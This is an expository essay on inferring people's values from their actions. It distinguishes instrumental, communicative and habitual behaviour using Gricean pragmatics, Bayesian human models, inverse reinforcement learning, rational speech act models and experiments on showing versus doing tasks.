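# Separating what a person does from what they mean to signal when inferring their values

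## Three readings of the same action

Value inference means estimating what a person wants or cares about from their actions, words or reactions. Economists use it to forecast how people would respond to a new tax or price. Machine-learning researchers use it so that robots and software can serve people's goals without a programmer having to specify them first. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey both traditions and find that they independently developed nearly the same mathematics. Researchers in both traditions cannot observe values directly, so they need a human model, which is an assumption about how a person's values produce their behaviour. They write it as the probability of an action given the values.

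People do the same thing for different reasons, which makes their values hard to infer from their actions. Suppose a man walks into an office kitchen stocked with green and black tea and takes a green tea bag. He may want to drink green tea. His choice is then an instrumental action, one that a person chooses for its effect on the world, regardless of who is watching. Or perhaps the office manager is there with next month's order form, and he picks green partly so that she will notice and order more of it. His choice is then a communicative action, one that a person chooses at least partly to change what an observer believes. Or he may have taken green tea from the same spot every morning for three years, and now does so while thinking about something else. His choice is then a habit, which a familiar situation triggers because the action was rewarding in the past, without him weighing what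 it is worth to him now.

His movement at the shelf looks the same under all three readings. If it is instrumental, it is decent evidence that he likes green tea. If it is communicative, it is better evidence, provided he is honest. If it is a habit, it may be no evidence of his present taste.

### Evidence and messages

The philosopher H. P. Grice gave the classic account of what separates a message from mere evidence in *Meaning* (1957). He compared spots on the skin, which mean measles, with three rings on a bus bell, which mean that the bus is full. The spots can mean measles only if the patient has measles, but the rings can mean that the bus is full even if the conductor is mistaken and it is not. Grice called the first kind of meaning natural and the second non-natural. Non-natural meaning depends on somebody's intention, which is why the message can be wrong.

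For Grice, a person means something by an act, in the non-natural sense, when they intend it to produce an effect in an audience *by way of* the audience recognising that intention. Wanting to make someone believe something is not enough. A man who leaves another man's handkerchief at a murder scene wants the detective to draw a conclusion, but he has not told the detective anything. Wanting it openly is not enough either. When Herod presents Salome with the head of John the Baptist, he wants her to believe that John is dead and to see that he wants this, but seeing the head would convince her whether or not she recognised his intention. Grice arrives at the further condition by comparing a photograph with a drawing. A compromising photograph of a man's wife will make him suspicious even if he comes across it by accident, but a drawing of the same scene will do so only if he thinks the artist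 is informing him and not just doodling. Similarly, a policeman who stops a car by waving relies on the driver recognising his intention, while one who stands in front of the car does not.

Communicative action, as defined above, is wider than this. It includes the planted handkerchief, which is meant to produce a belief but works only as long as nobody recognises that intention. This difference matters for value inference because recognition has opposite effects in the two cases. The policeman's wave works once the driver recognises it as a signal, whereas the handkerchief becomes worthless as evidence against its owner once the detective recognises that it was planted. A man who takes green tea to look health-conscious in front of his colleagues is closer to the handkerchief case. A system that correctly infers that he is signalling still has to determine whether the signal is honest.

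Grice's second contribution, in *Logic and Conversation* (1975), was to introduce the term implicature for what a speaker conveys beyond the literal content. The best-known example is a teacher's reference for a pupil who has applied for a philosophy job. The letter praises only the pupil's English and regular attendance. The teacher is cooperating, or he would not have written at all. He knows the pupil's philosophical work, and he knows that the reader wants to hear about it. The omission makes sense only if he thinks the pupil is no good at philosophy and would rather not write it down.

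This reasoning relies on what Grice called the Cooperative Principle, the expectation that people fit their contributions to the accepted purpose of the exchange. He broke it down into maxims: give as much information as the purpose requires, do not say what you believe is false or lack evidence for, be relevant, and be clear. *Conversational implicature* (Allott, 2018) describes working out an implicature as inference to the best explanation of why the speaker chose those words in those circumstances. This inference is not deductive, and it can be wrong.

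An implicature can also be cancelled without contradiction, either by an added clause or by a context that makes plain it does not apply. A stranded driver who hears that there is a garage round the corner will assume that it may be open and have petrol to sell. The speaker can add "but I think it closes at noon" without having said anything false. A natural sign, such as a patient's spots, cannot be cancelled. The man in the kitchen can withdraw his message by telling the manager not to order more green tea on his account, but he has still drunk the tea.

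Grice wanted to treat talking as one variety of purposeful behaviour, and he gave each maxim a nonverbal counterpart. For example, a person mending a car who needs four screws expects a helper to hand over four, not two or six. Because the maxims extend to actions, a theory of conversation can also help interpret what someone does with a tea bag.

### Noisy choice

Turning any of these readings into a number takes Bayes' rule. Write *v* for the person's values and *a* for the action. The system starts with a prior *P(v)*, its belief before seeing anything, and multiplies it by *P(a | v)*, the human model:

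$$P(v \mid a) = \frac{P(a \mid v)\,P(v)}{\sum_{v'} P(a \mid v')\,P(v')}$$

The result is its updated belief, called the posterior. An action is evidence for one set of values over another only to the extent that it is more probable under the first than under the second.

For instrumental action the usual human model is the noisy-rational or Boltzmann model. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, build a general account of learning from people on it. In its simplest form, if *R<sub>v</sub>(a)* is the reward that action *a* brings to a person with values *v*, then

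$$P(a \mid v) = \frac{\exp(\beta R_v(a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta R_v(a'))}$$

where the sum runs over everything the person could have done. The parameter β stands for how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they choose the best option almost every time. Say that green tea is worth one unit more than black to a man who likes it, and one unit less to a man who does not. With β at about 1.39, the first man takes green 80% of the time and the second man 20%. Starting from even odds, one green tea bag moves the system's belief that he likes green tea from 0.5 to 0.8.

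Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) does this on a larger scale, inferring the reward function that best explains a whole record of behaviour, including choices whose benefits come only later. The largest published real-world application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where a team fitted a 360-million-parameter model of route preferences to 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%. Driving suits the method well because few people choose a route to signal something to Google.

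Even there, the problem has no unique answer, because many reward functions fit the same behaviour. Rawat and Rust give an extreme case in which the reward of each action is set to the logarithm of how often the person takes it. The model then reproduces the behaviour perfectly, whatever the person wanted. For the man in the kitchen, this amounts to saying that he likes reaching to the left end of the shelf. That reward function may stop fitting if somebody rearranges the shelf, because reward functions that agree in one environment can predict different behaviour in another. Seeing the same person in two sufficiently different environments can narrow down the possible reward functions, provided the human model is right.

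IRL's standard human model, as described in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025), assumes a person who behaves optimally apart from some decision noise. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) objects that noise cannot account for all the ways in which people fall short of acting optimally. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards from Multiple Feedback Types* (2022) supports the model in part, reporting that a noisy-rational model can approximate many known systematic biases if the system learns β instead of fixing it, and that overestimating β does particular harm. A lower β makes the system draw conclusions more slowly, but the system still interprets a habit as a preference. As long as β is above zero, every further green tea bag counts as a little more evidence that the person likes green tea, and after enough mornings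 the system treats this as certain.

The Boltzmann formula also doesn't represent whether the person meant to communicate anything. Jeon and colleagues distinguish information that people communicate on purpose from information that they leak. For example, a robot could infer from a neat row of shoes at the front door that somebody in the house cares about tidiness. They fit both kinds into the same formula by changing the set of options and the way each option maps onto the robot's behaviour. They acknowledge that the system may guess the set of options wrong when it isn't observed directly.

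### Reasoning about a speaker who reasons about a listener

Communicative action needs a human model in which the person thinks about the observer. The standard one is the rational speech act (RSA) model, in which listener and speaker reason about each other by repeated use of Bayes' rule. Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021), in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, set it out in three layers. At the bottom is a literal listener, who hears an utterance *u* and rules out every state of the world *s* in which it would be false:

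$$P_{L_0}(s \mid u) \propto P(s)\cdot [\![u]\!](s)$$

Here u(s) is 1 if the utterance is true in that state and 0 if it is false. A speaker then chooses words by how well they would inform that literal listener, less the cost *C(u)* of saying them:

$$P_{S_1}(u \mid s) \propto \exp\big(\alpha\,[\log P_{L_0}(s \mid u) - C(u)]\big)$$

The parameter α does for the speaker what β does for the chooser. At the top, a pragmatic listener applies Bayes' rule to the speaker:

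$$P_{L_1}(s \mid u) \propto P(s)\cdot P_{S_1}(u \mid s)$$

A small game illustrates the layers. A blue square, a blue circle and a green square are on the table. The speaker has one of them in mind and may say one word: "blue", "green", "square" or "circle". No word carries a penalty, α is 1, and all three objects are equally likely beforehand. The speaker says "blue".

| | Blue square | Blue circle | Green square |
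|---|---|---|---|
| Literal listener's belief on hearing "blue" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Speaker's chance of saying "blue" for this object | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Pragmatic listener's belief on hearing "blue" | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 |

The listener's inference depends on the middle row. For the blue square, "blue" and "square" are equally good, since each leaves the literal listener with two candidates, so the speaker uses each half the time. For the blue circle, "circle" leaves only one candidate, which makes it twice as useful as "blue", so the speaker says it two times out of three. The speaker therefore says "blue" with probability 0.50 for the square and 0.33 for the circle, and a listener who knows this and hears "blue" favours the square by 0.6 to 0.4. As with the reference letter, the listener learns from what the speaker could have said but did not.

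Both the prior and α can change the answer. If the listener had thought the circle was twice as likely a topic as the blue square, they would still favor the circle after hearing "blue", with a probability of about 0.57. If the speaker tried harder to be clear, with α at 4, the listener's belief in the square would rise from 0.6 to about 0.89.

Frank and Goodman (2012), in *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*, tested how well the RSA model describes people by having online participants bet on words and objects in games of this kind. The model's predictions correlated with the bets at 0.98 for speakers and 0.99 for listeners. But Sikos, Venhuizen and colleagues (2021), in *Reevaluating pragmatic reasoning in language games*, found that pragmatic reasoning could pick out a single object in only about 17% of the original trials. In most of the others, either the word's literal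 meaning was enough to identify the object or nothing could identify it. Across three new experiments, a baseline listener that used only literal meaning and the prior salience of the objects did as well as RSA. Speakers were informative, but listeners rarely took advantage of it. The high correlation is therefore poor evidence that people interpret one another this way in a single anonymous trial on a web page, and it leaves open what they do when they have more reason to care what the other person means.

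An experiment in *Pragmatics as Social Inference About Intentional Action* (Bohn and Frank, 2025) bears more directly on actions. Adults saw a cartoon animal standing between two tables. One table held a single unfamiliar object, and the other held a copy of it and a second object. The animal turned to the table with two objects and asked for a "dax". If it had wanted the object that appeared on both tables, it could have turned to the table where that object lay alone, so participants should pick the second object. They did so in 80% of trials, where guessing would give 50%. They also picked it in 81% of trials when the animal only looked, and in 77% when it only pointed.

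Bohn and Frank then tested the same posture without the intention behind it. In one version, a tornado picked the animal up, spun it round and dropped it facing the fuller table, and the animal then made the same request. Participants chose the expected object 53% of the time, against 80% when the animal had turned by itself. The scene at the moment of choice was identical, so salience of the kind that Sikos and colleagues describe cannot easily explain the gap. Milder versions gave less clear results. The figure was 59% when the animal turned because a bell rang and 64% when it turned to greet a visitor. Neither differed reliably from its comparison condition, with only 30 participants in each experiment. People clearly drop the pragmatic inference when an action is plainly not a message. It is less clear what they do when an action has some other purpose but might also be a message, as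 is the case for most actions outside the laboratory.

### Putting the readings together

The same layers apply to the tea. The bottom layer is now a literal interpreter instead of a literal listener, and it assumes that the person simply acts to get what they want. Under the Boltzmann model above, it assigns a probability of 0.8 to the man liking green tea if he takes green, and 0.2 if he takes black. If α is about 2.1, a man who cares only about conveying his taste to this interpreter will take green with probability 0.95 if he likes it and 0.05 if he does not. A pragmatic interpreter assumes he chose in this informative way, so it can conclude more from the same choice.

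A habit needs no calculation about anyone. Let the man take green tea with probability 0.6 whether or not he still likes it. With a prior of 0.5 throughout, the three human models give these results:

| Reading | Chance of taking it if he likes it | Chance if he does not | Belief afterwards that he likes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instrumental | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Communicative | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
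| Habit | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

A system that does not know which reading is right can give each one a weight and average the human models before applying Bayes' rule. With *k* standing for the reading and *w<sub>k</sub>* for the probability, before the action, that the person is acting in that way,

$$P(v \mid a) = \frac{P(v)\sum_k w_k\,P(a \mid v, k)}{\sum_{v'} P(v')\sum_k w_k\,P(a \mid v', k)}$$

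Suppose the weights are 0.5 for the instrumental reading, 0.2 for the communicative and 0.3 for habit. The chance of a green tea bag is then 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.60 = 0.77 if he likes green tea, and 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.60 = 0.29 if he does not. Because the priors are equal, they cancel, and the posterior probability that he likes it is 0.77/1.06, or about 0.73. With weights of 0.8 for habit and 0.1 for each of the others, the posterior is only 0.56.

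More data does not necessarily help. Suppose the weights are unchanged but the man's habit is strong enough that he takes green tea with probability 0.95 whatever his taste. After he takes one green tea bag, the posterior probability that he likes green tea is 0.69. After ten in a row, if the same reading applies to all of them, it is 0.66. It falls slightly because ten identical choices are more typical of a strong habit than of a person who picks his favourite 80% of the time. After the same ten choices, a system with only the instrumental model would be almost certain that he likes green tea.

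The formula uses the same weights whatever the person's values are, which is a doubtful assumption because people tend to form habits around things they once liked. Letting the weights depend on *v* would fix this but add more numbers to estimate.

The weights must come mostly from something other than the action. In the first example, seeing the tea bag raises the probability of habit only from 0.30 to 0.34. Any system that learns from people faces this problem, whether the person is demonstrating a task, correcting a robot or clicking on a video. Grice listed the clues that people use with one another. They consider what would serve a purpose the person obviously has, so they assume that a man who has just put a cigarette in his mouth is probably reaching into his pocket for a light. They also give weight to plans the person announced beforehand, though a man who planned to throw a letter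 away may still find himself carrying it to the post. Sometimes they just ask. Grice thought that in a few very hard cases, such as a philosopher explaining an unclear passage of his own, the speaker's answer is more a decision about what he meant than a memory of it.

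## Doing a task and showing it to a learner

When a man picks up one tea bag, an onlooker can't easily tell whether he meant to signal anything. Longer actions can make this clearer, because they can be done in many ways, and people who are teaching choose different ways from people who only want to finish the task. Someone cooking a chicken for dinner washes their hands after touching the raw meat and moves on, while someone teaching a complete beginner may wash them slowly and make sure the beginner is watching, to show that raw meat must not touch other food.

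In *Showing versus Doing* (2016), Ho, Littman and colleagues started from this example and built a mathematical model of the difference. They then asked some people to do a task and others to show it to somebody else, and compared both groups' behaviour with the model.

### From doing to showing

The model begins with a person who is only doing the task. At any moment the person is in some state *s* and can take one of several actions, and a reward function *R* gives the reward of each state. *Q\*(s, a)* stands for the total reward the person can expect from taking action *a* now and acting as well as possible from then on. They choose by the Boltzmann rule:

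$$P_{\text{Doing}}(a \mid s, R) = \frac{\exp\big(Q^*(s,a)/\lambda\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big(Q^*(s,a')/\lambda\big)}$$

λ works as a temperature, although Ho and colleagues call it an inverse temperature. It equals 1/β, with β as in the earlier formula, so a larger λ means more random choices. The probability of a path *j* is the product of the probabilities of its steps.

Next comes an observer who sees the path, does not know the reward function, and works backwards with Bayes' rule:

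$$P_{\text{Observing}}(R \mid j) \propto P(R)\cdot P_{\text{Doing}}(j \mid R)$$

This observer is a literal interpreter because it assumes the person was only doing the task. It initially treats every reward function as equally likely.

A person who is showing the task chooses a path by how strongly it would convince that observer of the true reward function:

$$P_{\text{Showing}}(j \mid R) \propto P_{\text{Observing}}(R \mid j)^{\alpha}$$

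These probabilities add up to 1 across all the paths the person could take. This is the speaker from the rational speech act model, with the same α and with the cost term for speaking set to zero. The literal meaning of a path comes from the observer's assumption that people mostly move towards what they want, rather than from convention, as it does for a word.

The most convincing path may not be the most typical one. Ho and colleagues compare this to teaching the concept of even numbers. A teacher who picks three examples at random is as likely to pick 2, 2, 2 as 2, 18, 202, but a learner who sees 2, 2, 2 will probably conclude that the concept is the number two.

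They prove the same point about paths for a grid of six squares with two goals, X and Y. Say the grid is three squares wide and two high, with X in the top left corner, Y in the top right, and the person starting in the middle of the bottom row. The two shortest routes to X are left and then up, or up and then left. But going up first is also a sensible way to start toward Y. Using made-up numbers, suppose a person who wants X takes each route 45% of the time and ends up at Y by mistake the other 10%, usually by going up and then turning the wrong way.

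| Path | Chance if doing, goal X | Chance if doing, goal Y | Observer's belief in X | Chance if showing X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, then up (ends at X) | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.77 |
| Up, then left (ends at X) | 0.45 | 0.08 | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| Up, then right (ends at Y) | 0.08 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| Right, then up (ends at Y) | 0.02 | 0.45 | 0.04 | 0.00 |

The last column uses α = 10. Someone only doing the task has no reason to prefer either route to X, but someone showing it to a learner prefers the outside route, because a person who wanted Y would hardly ever take it.

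Roboticists had already studied the reverse situation, in which a robot moves and a person watches. Ho and colleagues cite *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, a 2013 paper by Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa. Predictable motion is what a person would expect from a robot whose goal they already know. Legible motion lets a person who does not know the goal work it out early. The two can conflict. When a robot arm reaches for the left of two cups, swinging out to the left at the start is more legible, but reaching straight for the cup is more predictable.

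The formula for showing includes the demonstrator's own reward only as the thing to teach, so a person who followed it would not care how long the demonstration took or how much reward they gave up. Ho and colleagues therefore cap the length of the paths and discard any that a person doing the task would not plausibly take. Within those limits, the model predicts that people will sometimes loop, repeating an informative move as long as they can return to where they started without suggesting something false.

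### Paths people take when they teach

In their first experiment, Ho and colleagues had 60 online participants move through a grid with three possible goals, and excluded one participant because of missing data. They told everyone where the reward was, then paid the Do group for reaching it and the Show group according to how well a partner did after seeing their moves. A path that ends at the goal already reveals the goal, so the Show group had no obvious need to choose a special route. Even so, for the two goals where the model favours one route, they took the more informative route on an average of 1.82 out of 3 trials, compared with 1.05 in the Do group.

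The Show group took the telling route about 61% of the time, and the Do group took it about 35% of the time without trying to teach anyone. The difference between the groups is clear (p < .001), but a single path is weak evidence about any one person. An observer who saw one person take the telling route could raise the probability that the person was teaching from 0.5 to only about 0.63.

People also taught in a way that the model did not predict. For the third goal, the model predicts no difference between the groups, but participants in the Show group more often changed direction at least twice on the way there. Ho and colleagues suggest that these participants were trying to look as if they were heading straight for the goal, which is hard on a grid without diagonal moves.

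The second experiment gave people more to teach. Another 60 participants, of whom 58 had complete data, walked across coloured tiles to a yellow goal. White tiles were always safe. Orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be either safe, worth zero points, or dangerous, losing the player two points, giving eight possible reward functions. Everyone knew which colours were safe. The Show group also knew that another person would watch them and then cross a different grid, where just copying the path would not help. That person's points would count towards the bonus of the participant they had watched.

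The Do group took efficient routes. The Show group made detours over several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when they could have used plain white ones, and looped back and forth where two safe colours met. They revisited squares 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 in the Do group. The groups did not differ in the points they won, because players lost no points for taking extra steps or stepping on safe tiles. The experiment therefore shows that people will teach when it takes only a little extra time, but not how much they would give up to do it.

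The showing model fitted the Show group better than the doing model did, even though the researchers let λ take whatever value suited the data. This suggests that the Show group were not simply more careless, because the doing model should then have fitted them once λ was high enough. For four of the eight reward functions, the doing model needed a higher λ for the Show group than for the Do group, in one case 0.30 against 0.02. In these cases, a system with only the doing model would treat people as less reliable when they were trying to help it.

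A learner that assumes the person is only doing the task might still learn more from someone who is trying to show it something. Ho and colleagues gave both groups' paths to maximum-likelihood IRL, a standard algorithm that makes this assumption and searches for the reward weights under which the observed path is most probable. It learned more accurate weights from the Show group. This makes sense because a person who steps onto an orange tile when a white one is available gives good evidence that orange is safe, whatever their reason.

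But the researchers also constrained the algorithm so that only the goal could have a positive weight. This rules out what may be the most tempting mistake, concluding that somebody who keeps circling on the orange tiles enjoys it. A kitchen robot would not usually have that constraint. Researchers have since used these data again to study what a robot should assume about the person it is learning from.

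### Weighing the lesson against the task

A father showing his daughter how to tie her shoes wants her to learn, and he also wants the shoes tied. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2021), in *Communication in action*, extend the model to people who want both. They distinguish instrumental planning, which considers what an action does to the world, from belief-directed planning, which also considers what it does to an observer's beliefs. In their notation *W* is the world, *O<sub>L</sub>* a literal observer, *G<sub>I</sub>* the person's instrumental goals and *G<sub>B</sub>* their goals for the observer's beliefs. The probability of a demonstration *D* is then

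$$P(D \mid W, O_L, G_I, G_B) = \sum_{\pi_B} P(D \mid \pi_B, W, O_L)\; P(\pi_B \mid W, O_L, G_I, G_B)$$

where the sum runs over possible plans π<sub>B</sub>. The person judges each plan by both kinds of effect, tends to choose a good one, and carries it out. Without any interest in the observer's beliefs, they are back to doing the task. A pragmatic observer applies Bayes' rule to this formula, and so asks which facts about the world, and which goals of either kind, would have led the person to act like that.

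The paper reports the coloured-tile task again, apparently with the same 58 participants, so this is not a replication. The new model gave no reliable improvement for the Do group (p = .15) but a very large one for the Show group. Ho and colleagues then tested it on a new task in which teaching could mean losing points. Eighty participants had to reach a goal worth 50 points, losing one point for every step and ten for landing on a red tile. Green "jumper" tiles sometimes carried them two squares instead of one. This happened three times in four on rounds when the jumpers were strong, and one time in four when they were weak. Participants in the Show group won or lost 50 points depending on whether a partner could tell if the jumpers were strong or weak.

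They jumped more than the Do group. Wanting to give the partner more data would explain that, but their extra risky jumps, in which a failure would land them on red, are harder to explain. A risky jump is more informative than a safe one only if the partner thinks about motives as well as outcomes, because people wouldn't try to jump over a red tile unless they expected the jumper to work. Simulated demonstrators took extra risky jumps when they planned for a partner that reasons about intentions, but not when they planned for one that only counts outcomes. People evidently expected their partners to infer intentions, and were willing to risk some points on that expectation.

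In this task, though, the belief-directed model also fitted the Do group reliably better than ordinary planning did, even though nobody had asked that group to communicate anything. The improvement was much smaller than for the Show group. A more flexible model of human behaviour can fit more of what people do, so a better fit is not enough to conclude that a particular person was signalling.

Other people then tried to learn from recordings of the demonstrations. The researchers told some of them that the demonstrator was deliberately communicating, and told the others nothing about the demonstrator's intention. With the coloured tiles, learning from a Show demonstration multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 1.5, and knowing the demonstrator's intention multiplied them by about 1.14. With the jumpers, Show demonstrations more than doubled the odds, and information about intentions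 made no difference. Ho and colleagues suggest that this was because the only possible answers were strong and weak, which left little to infer. In these games, learners gained much more from the demonstrator's effort to communicate than from knowing about that effort.

Intentions can matter more when the action is stranger. The same paper applies the model to an earlier experiment by Butler and Markman, in which an adult tidying a table put an unfamiliar block down on some paperclips, which stuck to it. The adult did this in one of three ways: seemingly by accident, saying "Oops!"; on purpose and silently; or on purpose after telling the child to watch. The four-year-olds then played with blocks that were not magnetic. Children who had been told to watch tried harder to pick up paperclips with these blocks than children in the other two groups, who did not detectably differ from each other.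 In the model, a literal observer dismisses the action as noise because it makes no sense as tidying, while a pragmatic observer can explain it as a lesson about magnets.

### Noticing that a movement is a signal

In that experiment the adult said "watch this", and in the tile games the researchers told people what was going on. Outside the laboratory, an observer often has to judge from the movement alone. In an episode of the sitcom *Seinfeld*, the characters argue about whether a waitress who scratched her cheek with her middle finger was insulting them or had an itch.

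An earlier study found that people do not always interpret a puzzling movement as a message. Schachner and Carey (2013), in *Reasoning about ‘irrational’ actions*, showed 128 adults a cartoon character who hopped, slid left, slid back, hopped and slid right. Twenty-six of them saw him among coloured balls and boxes, where these movements put each ball into the matching box, and all 26 said that he intended to sort the balls. The other 102 saw him in an empty space, and 50 of them (49%) said that the movements themselves were his goal. About a third thought he wanted something out of sight, such as an object too high to reach.

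These answers affected what people expected next. Of those who thought movement was Tim's goal, 84% expected the pattern to continue, compared with 58% of those who watched the same video but thought he had an outside goal. In a second experiment, Schachner and Carey showed some people Tim asleep while a machine pushed him along the same path. None of these 30 people said movement was his goal, whereas 14 of 30 did when he moved by himself.

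Schachner and Carey explain this with Bayes' rule. Every possible movement fits some movement-based goal, so there are a vast number of such goals, and each has a tiny prior probability. An outside goal, such as sorting balls, fits only a few movements, so when one of those occurs, the outside goal is much more probable. People therefore conclude that the movement itself was the goal only if it was clearly intentional and no outside goal explains it. Even then, Tim could be dancing, exercising or amusing himself without meaning to communicate anything.

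Royka, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *People infer communicative action through an expectation for efficient communication*, suggest that people expect a communicative movement to reveal efficiently that it has no external goal, meaning a goal of changing something in the physical world. Such a movement should be one that people rarely make when they do have an external goal. Many inefficient movements don't meet this standard. People with external goals often dodge obstacles or take wrong turnings, for example, so these movements are poor signals. Repetition is an easy way to make almost any movement rare, because someone who retraces their steps over and over without changing anything is unlikely to be fetching something.

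To test this they used a cover story from Royka, Aboody and Jara-Ettinger (2018), in *Movement as a message*. An anthropologist works on an island under thick trees. A helicopter crew can see her only as a moving dot on an infrared camera, and she sometimes walks in an agreed pattern to send them a message. American participants watched videos of the dot and rated from 1 to 7 how likely she was to be communicating. Royka and colleagues measured the rarity of a path *p* as

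$$r(p) = 1 - \frac{d^*(p)}{d(p)}$$

where *d(p)* is the distance she walked and *d\*(p)* is the shortest distance between her start and end points. A straight line scores 0, and a path that comes back to its start scores 1. Across 23 paths, rarity correlated with the ratings at 0.80, and at 0.87 in a replication with new participants. In another study they kept the total distance the same and varied only how often the path retraced itself. Each repetition added about 1.4 points to the rating.

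People might see a complicated path as a signal just because of how it looks, without reasoning about goals. Royka and colleagues tested this by drawing lakes closely along both sides of each path, so that a winding walk became the sensible way through. The average rating fell from 4.64 to 2.99, and in the replication from 4.92 to 3.06. According to their 2018 report of this study, the rating fell for every path except the straight one, which the lakes had made no more sensible.

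The formula for rarity is crude, since it treats all detours alike. Royka and colleagues therefore also built a model that considers every external goal *g* the walker could have. With *E* for the hypothesis that she has some external goal and *a* for her movements so far,

$$P(E \mid a) \propto \sum_{g} P(a \mid g)\,P(g \mid E)\,P(E)$$

The lower this probability falls, the more the movement should look like a message. The model's final values correlated with people's ratings at 0.77, but people gave higher ratings than the model to paths that doubled back and lower ratings to paths that wandered inefficiently in one general direction. The wandering paths also turn out to be pointless, but for a while she could have been going somewhere. People seem to give extra weight to how quickly a movement rules out external goals.

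The researchers then used videos of a woman who stops stirring a bowl and makes a movement such as wiping her hands. In a rare version she makes a similar movement where it could have no effect, and in a repetitive version she makes the ordinary movement three times. They showed pairs of videos to Yale students, residents of the Bolivian town of San Borja, and Tsimane' people, who farm and forage in the Bolivian Amazon. They asked each group in which video the woman was communicating. The table gives the share of trials in which people chose the altered movement over the ordinary one. Guessing would give 50%.

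| Participants | Rare movement | Repetitive movement |
|---|---|---|
| United States (40) | 84% | 91% |
| San Borja (40) | 61% | 76% |
| Tsimane' (120) | 56% | 63% |

All of these figures are reliably above chance, but 56% is not far above it. Royka and colleagues think that familiarity with experiments may explain the differences between groups, but they warn that the groups may also have understood the task differently. Asking indirectly, by having participants say whether the woman was alone, gave stronger results. When her movement was both rare and repetitive, Tsimane' participants inferred that somebody else was in the room on 79% of trials, and Americans did so on 95%. When her movements were ordinary, most people in both groups said that she was alone. The researchers excluded 26 Tsimane' participants who gave the same answer to every video, so the 79% describes only the remaining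 59, who were telling the videos apart in some way.

In nearly all of these studies, the researchers told participants to expect signals, and in most they said that about half the videos would contain one. Participants could therefore concentrate on which movements were messages, without wondering whether there were any. The studies also treated external goals and communication as alternatives. Royka and colleagues acknowledge that one action can have both, as when a person hammers in a nail to show an apprentice how to hold the hammer. The people on the coloured tiles were likewise all signalling while heading for a destination. This matters a good deal for robots that learn from demonstration, because most demonstrations combine a goal with communication.

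People adapt their signals to what the observer will find out of place. Royka, Schouwstra and colleagues (2021), in *I Know You Know I'm Signaling*, had people steer a robot arm over buttons on a screen and, when an alarm went off, warn a partner who could see the arm but not the buttons. The partner did not exist, so participants could not learn from feedback which signals worked. When all the buttons were in the top half of the screen, 69% of signals took place entirely in the bottom half, and most people who signaled there also repeated a movement, such as waving the arm back and forth. When the buttons covered the whole screen and left no empty area, people still used repetition, making nearly ten more repetitions in a ten-second stretch with an alarm than in one without.

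### Signals that look like ordinary efficiency

*Guiding Inference* (Royka, Török and Jara-Ettinger, 2023) describes an office worker who wants her boss to see that she is going to the copy room. One corridor leads only there, and another also leads to the break room. She takes the first, which signals where she is going without making her walk any farther.

Researchers tested this with 80 participants who had to reach one of three fruits on a grid with rocks in the way. One group only had to get to the fruit. The researchers told the other, the signalling group, that people would later watch their moves and try to guess the fruit as early as possible. The signalling group took no more moves than the other group, and 94% of all paths were as short as possible. But when a model observer was given those shortest paths move by move, it identified the right fruit sooner on paths from the signalling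 group. These participants had chosen routes that pointed away from the other fruits early, over others that were equally short.

A detector that looked for wasted movement would find nothing in any of these paths, but people did better. Forty-one new participants rated how likely each of 24 paths was to come from someone who was signalling, and their average ratings correlated at 0.65 with how often the path had actually come from a signaller. These participants knew that some players had been signalling, and Royka and colleagues leave open whether anyone would notice such a signal without being told to look for one.

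Sometimes the sender would rather the observer did not realise that an action was meant as a signal. Royka and colleagues give the example of someone who is walking behind a stranger late at night and crosses the road earlier than necessary so that the stranger won't worry about being followed. This works just as well if the stranger never realises that the crossing was meant to reassure them. In Grice's terms, it is closer to the planted handkerchief than to the policeman's wave, although unlike the handkerchief it is honest. The example suggests that inefficiency may serve mainly to show observers that an action is a signal, and that people leave it out when they only need the observer to reach the right conclusion.

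### What a detector would need

A machine that has to tell showing from doing therefore cannot rely on a threshold for strange or wasteful movement. It needs to compare how probable the path is under each reading. If it already knows the goal, the comparison is

$$\frac{P(\text{showing} \mid j)}{P(\text{doing} \mid j)} = \frac{P_{\text{Showing}}(j \mid R)}{P_{\text{Doing}}(j \mid R)} \times \frac{P(\text{showing})}{P(\text{doing})}$$

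and if it does not, it has to work out the reward function at the same time. In the six-square grid both routes to X are two moves long, but the outside route has probability 0.77 for someone showing and 0.45 for someone doing. A robot that gives teaching one chance in ten beforehand should raise this to 0.16 after seeing one trip by the outside route. After five such trips, if each is an independent choice, it should be at 0.62. Ho and colleagues ran a model observer of this general type, uncertain about both the task and the demonstrator's intentions, on their participants' recorded paths. It judged the Show group more likely to be communicating than the Do group in both of their tasks, though with the coloured tiles the difference was modest.

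To calculate the probability of doing, the machine needs a reasonable list of the possible goals and obstacles. Otherwise it will mistake a detour around an obstacle it has missed, such as a lake, for a signal. It also needs a rough estimate of how clumsy the person and the equipment are. In the robot-arm game, the arm lagged behind the player's mouse, and the least efficient movement in a ten-second stretch scored 0.43 on average on the formula for wasted distance, even when nobody had any reason to signal.

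To estimate the probability of showing, the learner needs to know what the person believes it can see and already knows. People signalled differently depending on where they thought their partner expected the buttons to be, and a demonstrator who believes the robot already knows orange is safe has no reason to loop over orange tiles. The prior probability that a person is signalling has to come from the situation. In the laboratory, about half the movements were signals because the researchers set it up that way, but a household robot may watch a person all day and receive only two minutes of teaching. A glance at the robot, or the word "watch", could easily be better evidence of signalling than anything in the shape of the path.

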